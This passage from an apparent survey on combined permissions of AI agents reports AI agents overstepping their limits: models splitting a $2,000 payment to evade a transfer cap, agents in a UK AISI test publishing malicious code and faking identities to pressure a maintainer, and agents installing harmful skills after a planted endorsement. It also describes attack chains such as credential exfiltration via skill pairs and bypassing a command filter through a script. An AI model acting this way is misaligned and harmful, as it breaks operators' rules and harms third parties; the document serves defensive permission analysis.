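The low rates for single skills are less informative than the differences between models, because a read-only skill cannot change anything and its rate is zero by design. With both skills and the neutral wording, harm ranged from 0% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 91.5% for DeepSeek-V4.

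In **trust transfer**, an agent treats one skill's approval as a reason to act. The researchers tested this by asking agents to install a harmful skill, either with no endorsement or after a security-review skill had endorsed it. They ran 401 trials in each condition on five models. The average rate of harmful installation rose from 1.10% without the endorsement to 83.89% with it. Four of the models installed the harmful skill in at least 96.5% of endorsed trials, and the fifth, Claude Opus 4.6, did so in 25.2%.

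This is the largest effect in SCR-Bench, but its interpretation depends on how much an agent should trust a reviewer. Companies install security-review tools so that others will rely on their verdicts. An agent that relies on a wrong verdict makes the same mistake as an employee who relies on a wrong audit. The danger is greatest when anyone can publish a skill labeled as a security review.

In **authorization confusion**, the agent treats advice as permission. For example, a skill might report that a request "appears documented", and the agent then approves the request as though someone with authority had signed it. The researchers tested ten models on 118 decisions in areas such as finance and privacy. The models approved 15.7% of the risky requests when shown unrelated text, 27.0% when shown an ordinary description of a related task, and 34.0% when shown strong advice from another skill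 that still didn't authorize anything.

Relevant background text alone accounted for the rise from 15.7% to 27.0%. No skill had passed anything to another in either condition, so this rise is not evidence that skills combine dangerously. The further rise to 34.0% is a better measure of what the advising skill contributed. On 52 cases that met a stricter standard, the researchers also tested a skill that reported plain findings without strong advice. Risky approvals were 18.4% with that skill, against 35.1% with related text alone, so an advising skill can lead to fewer risky approvals than a suggestive description of the task.

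Five models took all three tests. For risky approvals, the table gives the rate with strong advice, followed by the rate with unrelated text.

| Model | Capability flow, both skills, neutral wording | Harmful installation after endorsement | Risky approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.0% | 100.0% | 13.1% (8.7%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.3% | 25.2% | 17.6% (2.0%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.4% | 96.5% | 7.3% (9.5%) |
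| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 30.0% | 97.8% | 35.0% (10.0%) |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 75.5% | 100.0% | 47.3% (19.4%) |

Claude Opus 4.5 completed no harmful chains in the first test when the task was worded neutrally, but it installed the harmful skill in every endorsed trial of the second. A company that tested its agent only for capability flow would not have found out how the agent handles trust transfer.

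All of these tests took place in mock environments, with imitation files, services and approval systems. Researchers can establish cause in such environments because they can change one condition, hold the rest fixed and check what the agent did, but the results don't establish how often the harm occurs in ordinary work. The researchers wrote a harmful path into each capability-flow case, and the models completed it at an average rate of 33.6%. Estimating the rate in an office would also require knowing what share of the office's tasks contain such a path and how often a permission check or a colleague would interrupt it, neither of which SCR-Bench measures.

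### Pairs of unmodified public skills

In *Runaway Reaction*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 skills from two public registries and considered eight harmful behaviours, including stealing credentials and installing a backdoor. For each behaviour, they divided the necessary capabilities into two parts and chose 70 pairs of skills in which each skill supplied one part, making 560 pairs in all. About 98% of the skills in these pairs passed each of three security scanners that examine skills one at a time.

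The researchers then ran the unmodified pairs in a sandbox, with a prompt that described only a harmless task. They counted harm only when they could observe its consequence in the sandbox, regardless of what the agent reported. For comparison, they also ran pairs chosen at random and pairs chosen because their subject matter related to the harmful behaviour.

| How the researchers chose the pairs | Share that did harm |
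|---|---|
| Complementary capabilities | 17.0% |
| Related subject matter | 7.1% |
| At random | 3.1% |

In one example, one skill loads a project's settings from a file, including its passwords and access tokens. Another sends whatever data it receives to an outside web address. Developers have good reasons to install both. When the agent used them together, the second skill received the tokens and sent them out.

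The gap between 17.0% for complementary pairs and 3.1% for random pairs shows that the harm rate depends on what the skills can do together, and therefore on which pairs are tested. The 17.0% rate is relevant to attacks that steer users towards a particular pair, since an attacker would look for complementary skills. For accidental combinations, the random pairs look like the better guide, but people choose skills that work together, such as one that reads files and one that sends reports. The rate for the pairs people install could therefore be higher than 3.1%. It could also be lower, since many agents ask for confirmation or restrict where data may go. Surveying which sets of skills people install and measuring the harm rate on those sets would give a better estimate than another benchmark of chosen pairs.

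The 4% that Wang and colleagues estimated for ClawHub is the share of pairs in which a person found a risk plausible. Zhou and colleagues' 3.1% counts harm that an agent actually did, so it does not confirm that estimate.

### Disclosure without an attacker

Every leak described so far needed an attacker to plant text or somebody to select the skills. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that needs neither. A user asks an assistant to prepare a weekly expense report for a manager. The assistant reads a bank statement with a restaurant charge, a calendar entry for the lunch, a contact card identifying the guest as a competitor's recruiter, and a search for "non-compete validity". It then tells the manager that the user may be looking for another job.

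This is the mosaic theory applied to a single agent, and the researchers cite Pozen's article on the theory. They built 1,000 test cases. In each one, the conclusion must be sensitive, no single tool's result may be enough to support it, and some combination of two or more results must be enough. The agent must also be able to complete the task without stating the conclusion.

Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average but disclosed the sensitive conclusion in 88.6% of cases. With step-by-step reasoning switched on, four of the models still disclosed it in 81.4% of cases. Qiao and colleagues used fixed, invented tool results and put a piece of the secret in every result the task required. They say the benchmark does not estimate how often such disclosure happens in real use.

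For the company in the worked example, this weakens the assumption that the agent leaks records only when following instructions in an outsider's text. An agent that reads customer records and writes to outside suppliers might include a conclusion about a customer simply because it seemed helpful. This gives some support to the more cautious company, which treated the pair R and M as unsafe on its own. If W can also send data out, as with the alphabetical links, then R is unsafe with either W or M, and only 35 of the 64 sets remain safe.

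### Harm from one permission

Some failures that look like the result of combined permissions come from a single permission. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested two older open models, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, in a simulated bank whose rules limited each transfer to $1,000 and forbade splitting a payment to get around the limit. Each model received the same requests with and without a transfer tool.

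Without the tool, Llama never recommended breaking the rules, and Mistral recommended it in at most 18% of cases, depending on the type of request. With the tool, when the payment was described as an internal correction, Llama made or attempted forbidden transfers in 85% of cases and Mistral in 76%. One agent, asked to move $2,000, sent $1,000 twice. The two conditions aren't fully comparable, because a model without the tool can only recommend a forbidden transfer. Still, a reviewer who had tested Llama only in conversation would have badly underestimated how often it would break the rules as an agent.

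The agent needed only permission to make transfers, which it used twice. The harm came from the combined amount, so a limit on the daily total would have contained it, but the limit on each transfer did not.

A more serious case came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* describes a July 2026 test in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet. In the worst sequence, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

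Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run, and the five remaining models took none in their combined 44 runs. These proportions are weak evidence about ordinary use, because AISI had switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and a faulty prompt sometimes led the agent to believe that the challenge had no legitimate solution. Most of the actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent.

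One broad permission explains the incident better than a combination of narrow ones. AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools, and the same access let them open accounts, publish code and write to strangers. Bhushan (2026), in *AI agents don't have to break security controls to go rogue*, likewise attributes the incident to agents being able to do more than their operators meant to allow. The AISI agents didn't have to defeat any isolation, unlike the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face the same month.

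The broad permission still contained a combination, because the attempt on the software project required the agent both to publish code and to pose as several people. AISI had not granted these abilities separately, so nobody was prompted to ask whether they were safe together. AISI is now adding detailed network controls to these tests, so that it can allow downloads without allowing everything else. In the worked example, a grant called "internet access" would have given the office agent both W and M in a single line of the table.

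## Computing everything a set of permissions can lead to

A reviewer can trace by hand what the office agent could do with six grants and three rules. A company with hundreds of grants needs a program that takes a set of permissions and works out everything it can lead to. No program can do this for every access-control system, but a short program can do it for rules like the company's, in little more time than it takes to read the rules.

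### A question no algorithm can answer

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) describes a computer's permissions as a table. Each row stands for a subject, meaning a user or a running program, and each column for an object, meaning anything a subject might act on, such as a file or another subject. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks that certain rights are present and, if they are, carries out a few basic steps, which can add or delete a right, or create or destroy a subject or object. For example, one command checks that a person owns a file and then gives a friend the right to read it.

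The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell of the table that lacked it. A file's owner can usually grant rights to it, so the answer would often be trivially yes. Harrison and colleagues therefore suggest first removing from the table anyone the reviewer trusts not to pass the right on.

They proved that the safety question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer it correctly for every system and every starting table. Their proof uses the Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape divided into cells, with one symbol in each, and a head positioned at one cell. At each move it reads the symbol there, writes a new one, changes its internal state and moves the head one cell left or right. The commands of an access-control system can imitate all of this:

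- Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and each subject owns the next one, which keeps the cells in order.
- The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself.
- The machine's current state becomes another such right, which only the subject at the head's position has.
- Each possible move becomes a command. It checks for the right state and symbol, deletes them and enters the new ones.
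- If the head moves beyond the last cell used so far, the command creates a new subject.

The right that stands for the machine's final state enters the table if and only if the machine reaches that state. No algorithm can determine this for every Turing machine, so no algorithm can answer the safety question in every case.

The theorem rules out a general-purpose checker, but Harrison and colleagues note that a particular system can still be proved safe. They also showed that the question can be undecidable even for a single fixed set of commands, if the checker must handle every starting table.

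The proof depends on the power to create new subjects without limit. If no command can create anything, there are only finitely many possible tables, so a program could try them all. Even then the question is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and every known method can take exponentially long. According to *Decidability* (2014), a set of lecture slides on computer security, the general question stays undecidable if commands can create but never delete or destroy. It becomes decidable if each command also checks only one condition.

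### The take-grant model

One response was to study a particular set of commands instead of all possible ones. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, warned that simple protection commands can interact in extremely complex ways, which informal arguments often miss. The take-grant model has only four commands. Snyder (1980), in *Theft and Conspiracy in the Take-Grant Protection Model*, sets them out:

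- **Take:** a subject with the take right over something can copy any right that thing has.
- **Grant:** a subject with the grant right over something can give it any right the subject has.
- **Create:** a subject can create a new subject or object, with any rights over it.
- **Remove:** a subject can give up its own rights over something.

These commands can move rights in unexpected directions. Suppose Carol can read the payroll file, and Dana has the grant right over Carol. Dana can give rights to Carol but seems unable to get any from her. They can get around this in four steps:

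1. Dana creates a mailbox, with take and grant rights over it.
2. Dana gives Carol the grant right over the mailbox.
3. Carol uses it to give the mailbox the right to read the payroll file.
4. Dana takes that right from the mailbox.

When every party is a subject, meaning that it can act, one party can obtain a right if and only if somebody already has it and a chain of take and grant rights connects the two. The direction of each link doesn't matter. Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed that a program can check this in linear time, meaning time proportional to the size of the system. The program starts from one party and follows links, visiting each party and link at most once. Files and other passive objects complicate the conditions because they cannot act, but the test still takes linear time.

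The test assumes that everyone cooperates, as Carol did. Snyder also considers theft, in which nobody who originally has the right may grant it to anyone. The original holders can still take part in other ways, perhaps after being tricked. Assuming full cooperation is reasonable for AI agents that follow injected instructions, though it may seem too pessimistic for people in an office.

*Practical Take-Grant Systems*, a doctoral thesis, extends the model and uses it to look for weaknesses in an existing computer system. But the model only traces how rights spread from one party to another. It could show that the office agent can obtain R, W and M, but it cannot express that the three together give LEAK, which requires rules with several preconditions.

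### The closure algorithm

The closure of a set of permissions is everything reachable from it by applying all known rules until nothing new appears. Under those rules, a set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden outcome.

An obvious method is to go through the whole list of rules repeatedly until a full pass adds nothing. This works, but it rereads every rule on every pass. Spera gives a faster version that counts how many of each rule's preconditions are still missing. In the steps below, an "item" is a grant or an outcome.

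1. Set each rule's counter to the number of its preconditions. For each item, list the rules that have it as a precondition.
2. Mark every grant the agent holds as reached, and put it in a queue.
3. Remove one item from the queue. Subtract 1 from the counter of every rule that has it as a precondition.
4. If a counter falls to 0, the rule takes effect. Mark its results as reached, and add to the queue any that are new.
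5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the queue is empty. The items marked as reached are the closure.

For example, an agent might have permissions W, E, A and J, but not R or M. Under rule 1, R, W and M together give LEAK. Under rule 2, E, A and J together give RUN. Under rule 3, RUN gives R and M.

| Item removed from the queue | Rule 1 counter | Rule 2 counter | Rule 3 counter | Newly reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
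| (start) | 3 | 3 | 1 | W, E, A, J |
| W | 2 | 3 | 1 | |
| E | 2 | 2 | 1 | |
| A | 2 | 1 | 1 | |
| J | 2 | 0 | 1 | RUN |
| RUN | 2 | 0 | 0 | R, M |
| R | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| M | 0 | 0 | 0 | LEAK |
| LEAK | 0 | 0 | 0 | |

The program produces RUN first, then R and M, then LEAK. If it records which rule produced each item, a reviewer can trace LEAK back to the original four grants and see where to break the chain. Without J, the program would stop after W, E and A with rule 2's counter at 1, and the reviewer could see from this that one more grant would give the agent RUN.

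The algorithm is fast because each item enters the queue at most once, so the program counts each precondition of each rule at most once. The three rules have seven preconditions in all, and the run above made seven subtractions. In Spera's notation, the running time is O(n + mk) for n items and m rules with at most k preconditions each. A company with 100 grants and 1,000 rules of up to five preconditions would need at most 5,000 subtractions to check one agent. Testing every triple of grants would take far more checks, and the closure covers combinations of every size. (It tests one set of grants, though, and does not list all the dangerous ones.)

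Updating the closure when the company adds a rule also takes little computation. The program checks whether the agent's closure contains all the rule's preconditions. If it does, the program adds the rule's results and continues from there; otherwise, the closure stays the same. Deleting a rule can shrink the closure, and then the program has to start again.

### Lost permissions and used-up resources

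The algorithm never removes anything from the set of reached items, although real permissions expire and real resources run out. Ignoring these losses can only make the closure too large. The closure starts with everything the agent has. Each action then uses things already in the closure, so the closure also contains whatever the action produces, and a loss never gives the agent anything new. The agent therefore never has anything outside the closure, and if LEAK is not in the closure, no sequence of actions under those rules can reach it.

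Ignoring losses is often realistic too. Suppose the company never lets the agent hold E and A at the same time. The agent can still edit a script, give up E, receive A a week later and approve its own edit, because the edited script remains.

However, ignoring losses sometimes causes a false alarm. Suppose the agent has W and a single-use pass that it can exchange for either R or M. The algorithm doesn't use up the pass, so it reaches R, then M, then LEAK. But the agent can never have both R and M, so it can't reach LEAK.

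To rule out such false alarms, a program has to track what the agent has lost at each point. This is a planning problem, the task of finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Bylander (1994), in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning*, studied a standard version in which each action has preconditions and can make facts true or false. He found that the cost of deciding whether any plan exists depends heavily on what the actions may do:

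| What the actions may do | Difficulty of deciding whether a plan exists |
|---|---|
| Require facts to be true, and make facts true | Polynomial time |
| Require facts to be true or false, and make facts true | NP-complete |
| Require facts to be true or false, and make facts true or false | PSPACE-complete |

The closure algorithm handles the first row. The second row contains NP-complete problems, whose solutions are easy to check but which no known method solves quickly in every case. A rule describing an attack that works only while a monitor is switched off would belong in this row. A reviewer can move such a rule into the first row by deleting the condition about the monitor, which again errs on the safe side.

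Even with small rules, the problem can still fall in the third row. It remains PSPACE-complete when each action requires at most two facts to be true, requires none to be false, and changes at most two.

Plans can also be longer when actions can make facts false. If actions only make facts true, each action in a shortest plan must add at least one fact, so the plan never needs more actions than there are facts, or at most six actions for six facts. Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS¹₁*, examined systems in which each action has one precondition and one effect, which can make a fact either true or false. With six facts, some goals take at least 39 actions to reach. Confirming that no system of this size needs more took about two weeks of computing.

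Finding a shortest plan is hard even without losses. Bylander showed that it is NP-complete when each action has only one precondition and one result, both positive. A company can quickly find out whether its agent can reach LEAK, and get one route to it, but finding the route with the fewest steps may take much longer.

Creation needs separate treatment because it made the general safety question undecidable. If an agent can open new accounts, a reviewer cannot list them all in advance, but can treat them as a single account with all their permissions combined. Any rule that only requires certain permissions to be present will still take effect, so this too errs on the safe side. This method fails for a rule that requires two different people, such as a second signature on a payment, because an agent could supply both signatures from two accounts. The reviewer would have to let the combined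 account count as several people.

Whether losses can be ignored also depends on the question being asked. In *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found an error in one of the 1976 proofs, which wrongly assumed that losses didn't matter. Under the 1976 definition, a leak occurs whenever a right enters a cell that doesn't currently contain it, so deleting a right and restoring it counts as a leak. The company asks only whether LEAK or RUN can ever happen, so this problem doesn't arise.

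### Attack graphs and cloud roles

Network security provides a practical test of the method. An attack graph shows how an intruder could move through a network from machine to machine. *A Scalable Approach to Attack Graph Generation* (Ou, Boyer and McQueen, 2006) derives these graphs from rules with several preconditions. Under one rule, an attacker can run code on a machine if the machine runs a certain service, the service has a known flaw that lets outsiders take control, and the attacker can reach the service over the network.

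In their example, an attacker on the internet exploits a flaw in a company's web server. The firewall lets the web server connect to a file server, so the attacker can reach that server and change its files, either through a second flaw or because of a careless sharing setting. An office workstation loads programs from the file server. The attacker replaces one of them with a malicious version and waits for somebody to run it. The firewall blocks connections from the internet to both the file server and the workstation, but the attacker reaches them through this chain of steps.

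Earlier tools tracked the state of the whole network after each step. When Ou and colleagues tried one on a network of 10 machines with five flaws each, it took about 15 minutes and produced a graph with 10 million edges. Much of the graph was duplication, because the tool counted the same independent steps in a different order as a different attack. Ou and colleagues based their own tool on the assumption that attackers never lose a privilege, so each privilege needs to appear only once. It handled fully connected networks of 1,000 machines on an ordinary computer of the time.

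Cloud computing has a close counterpart to the office agent's third rule. In Amazon Web Services (AWS), a role is an identity with its own permissions, which a program can use while it runs. According to AWS's *How to use the PassRole permission with IAM roles*, a developer who sets up a function with a role needs two permissions, one to create the function and one to pass it that role. AWS refuses the request if either is missing. Whenever the function runs, it acts with the role's permissions. As a rule for the closure algorithm, this becomes:

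create a function + pass it a role + trigger the function gives the role's permissions

The developer chooses what the function does, so a developer who can pass it a powerful role has all of that role's permissions in practice. AWS therefore tells administrators to make sure users cannot pass roles with more permissions than the users themselves should have. Some scanners look for specific pairs of permissions. Datadog's *User with privilege escalation by actions iam passrole and ec2 runinstances* flags any user who can both start a virtual machine and pass it any role. Passing a role leaves no log entry of its own, so an investigator has to look for the event that created or changed the function.

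A chain of roles contributed to the 2019 breach at the bank Capital One, which exposed more than 100 million customer records. Hu and Khurshid (2023), in *TAC*, say the attacker controlled a cloud server whose role had permission to take on a second role, which could read the stored data. Their tool, TAC, finds such chains as the closure algorithm does, by passing permissions along these links until nothing changes.

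### When the rule list is incomplete

If a rule is missing from the list, the closure can be too small, and a dangerous set then looks safe. The company could lose its customer records as a result, which is worse than the false alarms caused by ignoring losses.

Hu and Khurshid show how easily experts miss rules, even in a well-documented system. They checked more than 14,000 AWS operations by hand to see which could pass permissions from one party to another, and derived 219 rule templates in five categories. None of the four existing detectors they checked fully covered any of the categories. One widely used tool had 21 known patterns. Two of the detectors did not cover delegation at all, in which one party gets the cloud service to give permissions to another, although 149 of the 219 templates involve it. TAC also found escalations in real companies' systems that every existing detector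 had missed.

A systematic review like this is possible because AWS publishes a list of its operations. A general-purpose tool such as a command shell has no comparable list, because it runs whatever command its user types, using any program on the machine. Suppose the company gives the office agent a seventh grant, S, a shell on the server that runs the job, so that the agent can read log files. If the server is connected to the internet, the agent can use standard programs to fetch web pages, so S gives W. If the job's password is in a file the shell can read, S also gives RUN. RUN gives R and M, and the agent has reached LEAK from a single grant. A reviewer might miss this by writing down only "S gives log files".

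The cautious way to handle a shell is to write one broad rule that S gives everything the shell's account can do or read. This is Miller's safe but pessimistic assumption that a program will do anything its permissions allow. The rule is useful only if the account has few permissions. The alternative is to replace the shell with a tool that runs only a short list of commands, such as a log search, and write rules for each command.

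Other rules depend on what the agent can do, so the number of safe sets can change even when the company's grants stay the same. The company assumes that colleagues check scripts before approving them, so an agent with E and J but not A cannot reach RUN. A more capable model might hide malicious code well enough for a colleague to approve it. Then E + J gives RUN, and the number of safe sets drops from 49 to 42. If a colleague would also routinely start the job, E alone gives RUN and only 28 sets remain safe.

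Models can differ in this respect. In the AISI incident, only two of the seven models misused their internet access. The difference may reflect willingness as much as ability, but a rule list based on the other five would have missed what those two did.

A company can look for missing rules by giving the agent its real grants in a sealed copy of the company's systems and rewarding it for reaching LEAK or RUN. If the agent reaches one that isn't in the closure, the list is missing a rule, which the company can identify from the agent's log. If the agent fails, the list may still be incomplete, because a later model or a determined attacker might find a route this one missed. The company therefore has to repeat the test whenever it changes the model, even if the grants stay the same.

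## Finding the smallest dangerous combinations

The closure algorithm shows whether a set of grants can reach a forbidden outcome, but not which of the grants make that outcome possible. The company needs to know this before it can decide which grants to withdraw. A list of the office agent's 15 unsafe sets would be little help, because most of them also contain grants that don't contribute to the harm.

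A minimal unsafe set is a set of permissions that allows a forbidden outcome, but no longer does if any one permission is removed. The office agent has two, {R, W, M} and {E, A, J}. The set {R, W, M, E} is unsafe but not minimal, because it still allows LEAK without E.

Under a given list of rules, a set of grants is unsafe if and only if it contains at least one minimal unsafe set. Any set that contains one is unsafe, because extra grants never remove anything from the closure. Conversely, a reviewer can take any unsafe set and keep removing grants for as long as the rest stays unsafe. This process must end, and it leaves a minimal unsafe set contained in the original. In the worked example, eight of the 64 sets contain {R, W, M} and eight contain {E, A, J}. Only the full set contains both, so 8 + 8 − 1 = 15 sets are unsafe.

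The minimal unsafe sets depend on what the company forbids. Suppose it decides that rogue code matters only if customer records get out, and forbids only LEAK. The minimal unsafe sets are then {R, W, M} and {W, E, A, J}, because RUN supplies R and M. Both contain W, so withdrawing W alone prevents LEAK. If the company also forbids RUN, it must withdraw at least two grants, one from each triple.

### Spera's account of safe sets

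Spera gives the most detailed formal treatment of minimal unsafe sets for AI agents. The central proof shows that two agents that are safe separately can be unsafe together. It uses only three items, u₁, u₂ and a forbidden f, and one rule, that u₁ and u₂ together give f.

Spera also notes that every part of a safe set is safe, but that merging two safe sets can produce an unsafe one. For example, {R, W, E} and {M, A, J} are both safe, but together they contain all six grants, which is an unsafe combination. The company can therefore withdraw a grant without a new review, but it has to check the new combination before adding one.

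The paper's best-known figure is that 42.6% of agent tasks contain conjunctions. Spera applied an automatic rule to 900 recorded tasks from two public benchmarks, marking a task if any step needed several tools' results at once. The rule marked 383 tasks, or 47.4% of one benchmark's tasks and 36.5% of the other's. As a check, two people labelled a tenth of the tasks by hand. The paper lists results for two further datasets as pending.

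The 42.6% figure comes from ordinary, harmless tasks, so it measures how often tools depend on one another, not how many agents or tool sets are unsafe. For example, finding the cheapest trip from flight and hotel searches counts as a conjunction. The result is a good reason to use a checker that can handle rules with several preconditions.

### Checking the other theorems

Several of the paper's other results fail on small examples. For instance, Spera states that the gain from a permission, meaning the number of items it adds to the closure, is submodular: a permission never adds more to a larger set than to a smaller one within it. The paper's own three-item example contradicts this. There, u₂ adds one item, itself, to the empty set, but it adds two items, itself and f, to a set that already contains u₁, because f enters the closure only when both u₁ and u₂ are present.

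If the theorem were true, a set of permissions could never add more than its members add separately, and aggregation risk of this kind would not exist. Spera also uses the theorem to guarantee that an agent gets at least 63% of the best possible gain by picking the most productive permission at each step. This guarantee can fail. Suppose an agent may receive two more permissions, where X and Y each unlock one new thing, while P and Q unlock nothing separately but 100 things together. The agent would pick X and Y, for a gain of 4 counting the permissions themselves, although P and Q would have given 102.

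A reviewer can quickly check whether a given set is a minimal unsafe set by running the closure algorithm once on the whole set, to confirm that it reaches a forbidden outcome, and once more for each member with that member left out, to confirm that the rest does not. For {W, E, A, J}, with only LEAK forbidden, that takes five runs. This seems to conflict with another theorem, that the problem is coNP-complete. If it were, no known method would solve it quickly in every case.

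Logicians call this task axiom pinpointing, which means finding a minimal group of statements from which a conclusion follows. Peñaloza's (2020) survey of the field, *Axiom Pinpointing*, gives the same check and concludes that it takes polynomial time whenever one can test in polynomial time whether the conclusion follows. This result and Spera's theorem can both be true only if P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Spera (2026) repeats the theorem's claim in *Capability Safety as Datalog*, which translates the framework into Datalog, a rule-based language for querying databases. The translation is still useful because it lets a company compute closures with existing database software.

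Spera also proposes an audit map that would show everything an agent could safely gain. The proof relies on a "first-step lemma" that any new permission the company can safely add must complete a rule, meaning the agent already has everything else the rule requires. An office agent that has only R is a counterexample. The company can safely add any one of the other five grants, but none completes a rule, since LEAK still needs both W and M. In proving the lemma, Spera assumes that the closure grows only when a rule takes effect, but adding W puts W itself in the closure. The map can therefore leave out outcomes that need two new permissions.

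The paper claims that two safe sets can never be unsafe together in an ordinary graph, which consists of points joined by arrows. This is partly right. It is true if the permissions are the points and each arrow means that one permission is enough to obtain another, because anything reachable from the two sets together is then reachable from one of them.

A reviewer can find many chained leaks with a plain diagram of where data can go, in which each permission is an arrow. Suppose one agent may copy files from a private folder to a shared folder, and another may publish whatever is in the shared folder. Neither arrow leads from the private folder to the public by itself, but the two together do. In Peñaloza's running example, the statements are also arrows, and a minimal group is a path with no detours.

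A mistake in Spera's companion paper, *From Workflow Automation to Capability Closure* (2026), shows how easily a list made by hand goes wrong. It describes a telephone company whose customer-service agents have 12 possible capabilities, linked by six rules. One forbidden outcome is the bulk export of account data. The paper treats a billing agent, a service agent and a payment agent as safe individually, but all three can classify a customer's request and look up the customer's record. Under the paper's rules, these two capabilities are enough:

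1. Classifying a request gives access to billing history.
2. Classifying a request and looking up the customer give access to payment details.
3. Billing history and payment details give bulk export.

All three agents are therefore unsafe before they meet. The paper lists two minimal unsafe sets, but applying its rules in full gives five. In a sample session, the paper labels an agent safe even though the closure printed beside it contains both billing history and payment details. The check looked for that dangerous pair in the agent's starting grants instead of its closure, which is everything it could reach. A company can safely compare starting grants with a list of minimal sets only if the list is complete. Otherwise, it should compute the closure and look for the forbidden outcome there.

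### What is easy and what is hard

Finding one minimal unsafe set is easy. Peñaloza describes a method that starts with an unsafe set and removes each member in turn, restoring it only if the remaining set is safe. Starting with all six grants and only LEAK forbidden, the method first drops R, because the agent can still get R through RUN. It then keeps W, drops M for the same reason as R, and keeps E, A and J, which leaves {W, E, A, J}.

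This set is minimal, since LEAK needs all four of its members, but it isn't the smallest, because {R, W, M} has only three. Trying the grants in the opposite order would have led to {R, W, M}. We don't know in advance which order will give the smallest set.

There may be too many minimal unsafe sets to list in practice. Suppose a theft takes ten steps, and the company has two interchangeable tools for each step. Every minimal unsafe set contains one tool per step, so 20 grants produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 minimal sets. With 30 steps and 60 grants, there are more than a billion. Limiting each rule to a few preconditions doesn't make the list manageable, though Spera suggests it does. The rule that needs all ten steps can be split into a chain of nine rules, each adding one more step to those already completed. No rule then has more than two preconditions, but there are still 1,024 minimal sets.

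Finding the smallest unsafe set is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in planning. In the same theft, if some tools can do several of the steps, the smallest unsafe set is the smallest selection of tools that covers every step. This is the hitting set problem, which is to choose as few items as possible from several groups so that every group contains at least one of them. Here each group consists of the tools that can do one step. Any hitting set problem can be written as a list of rules in this way, so a fast method for finding the smallest unsafe set would also be a fast method for solving every hitting set problem.

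The company faces the same problem when it looks for the fewest grants to withdraw. The groups are now the minimal unsafe sets, and the company must withdraw at least one grant from each to break them all.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Decide whether a set is unsafe | One closure run |
| Decide whether a set is minimal unsafe | One run, plus one per member |
| Find one minimal set inside an unsafe set | One run per member |
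| List all minimal unsafe sets | Exponential in the worst case |
| Find the smallest unsafe set | NP-hard |
| Find the fewest grants to withdraw | NP-hard |

The hard tasks matter less than they seem to, because the company can check a request for a new grant without a list of minimal sets. It can run the closure algorithm on the agent's current grants plus the new one. The difficulty arises when the company has to repair permissions it has already given out.

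Even then, an approximate answer may be good enough. If the company has a list of dangerous sets, it can withdraw the grant that appears in the most sets, cross out the sets this breaks, and repeat until none are left. For 100 dangerous sets, this method never withdraws more than about 5.2 times the minimum number of grants. Sometimes the company will prefer to withdraw more than the minimum because doing so disrupts less work. If it forbids only LEAK, withdrawing W is enough, but that might stop the agent from doing most of its work. Withdrawing both M and J would also break {R, W, M} and {W, E, A, J}, and might add only a few minutes a day to a colleague's work.

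### Where the rules come from

Minimal unsafe sets are only as reliable as the rules they are based on, and experts wrote many of those rules by listing combinations that worried them. The lethal trifecta is one such rule. Kirin, a tool that William Enck, Machigar Ongtang and Patrick McDaniel introduced for Android phones in 2009, used earlier rules of this kind. Before a phone installed an app, Kirin checked the app's requested permissions against nine rules, most of which forbade a combination of two or three permissions. One rule blocked any app that could detect phone calls, record sound and use the internet, because such an app could eavesdrop on conversations and send out the recordings.

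The researchers tested Kirin on 311 popular apps, and ten broke a rule. Five of these had functions the researchers considered dangerous. The other five needed their permissions for their advertised features. A rule about permissions can't separate these two groups, because it describes what an app could do and not what its developer intends.

In a later comparison, Kirin's rules flagged about 39% of known malicious apps and about 4% of ordinary ones. One reason for the low detection rate is that some malware doesn't need a combination of permissions. The most common family in a collection of 5,560 malicious apps made money by sending texts to premium-rate numbers, which an app can do with a single permission.

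The comparison also included statistical scores. Adding up how unusual each permission was on its own worked almost as well as modeling which permissions tend to occur together. This suggests that much of the malware stood out because it requested rare permissions. A score based on rarity would not flag the office agent, because its six grants are all ordinary.

Rules can also come from software that reads the code of an agent's tools and works out how data could pass between them. *Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents such a scanner for Model Context Protocol servers. The scanner finds the code behind each tool, and a language model describes what the tool takes in and what it can affect. The scanner links one tool to another wherever the first could supply or prepare something the second uses, then follows chains of these links to possible harms. Fixed checks discard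 chains whose steps don't fit together, and the model drafts an attack for each remaining chain.

One of their examples closely resembles grants E and J. A server has one tool that writes files and another that runs commands but refuses dangerous ones, such as deleting files. An attacker can write the forbidden command into a script and then ask the second tool to run the script. The second tool checks only the text of the request, which doesn't contain the forbidden command. Ordinary program analysis would miss the connection because neither tool's code calls the other. The agent or its user connects them by using one after the other.

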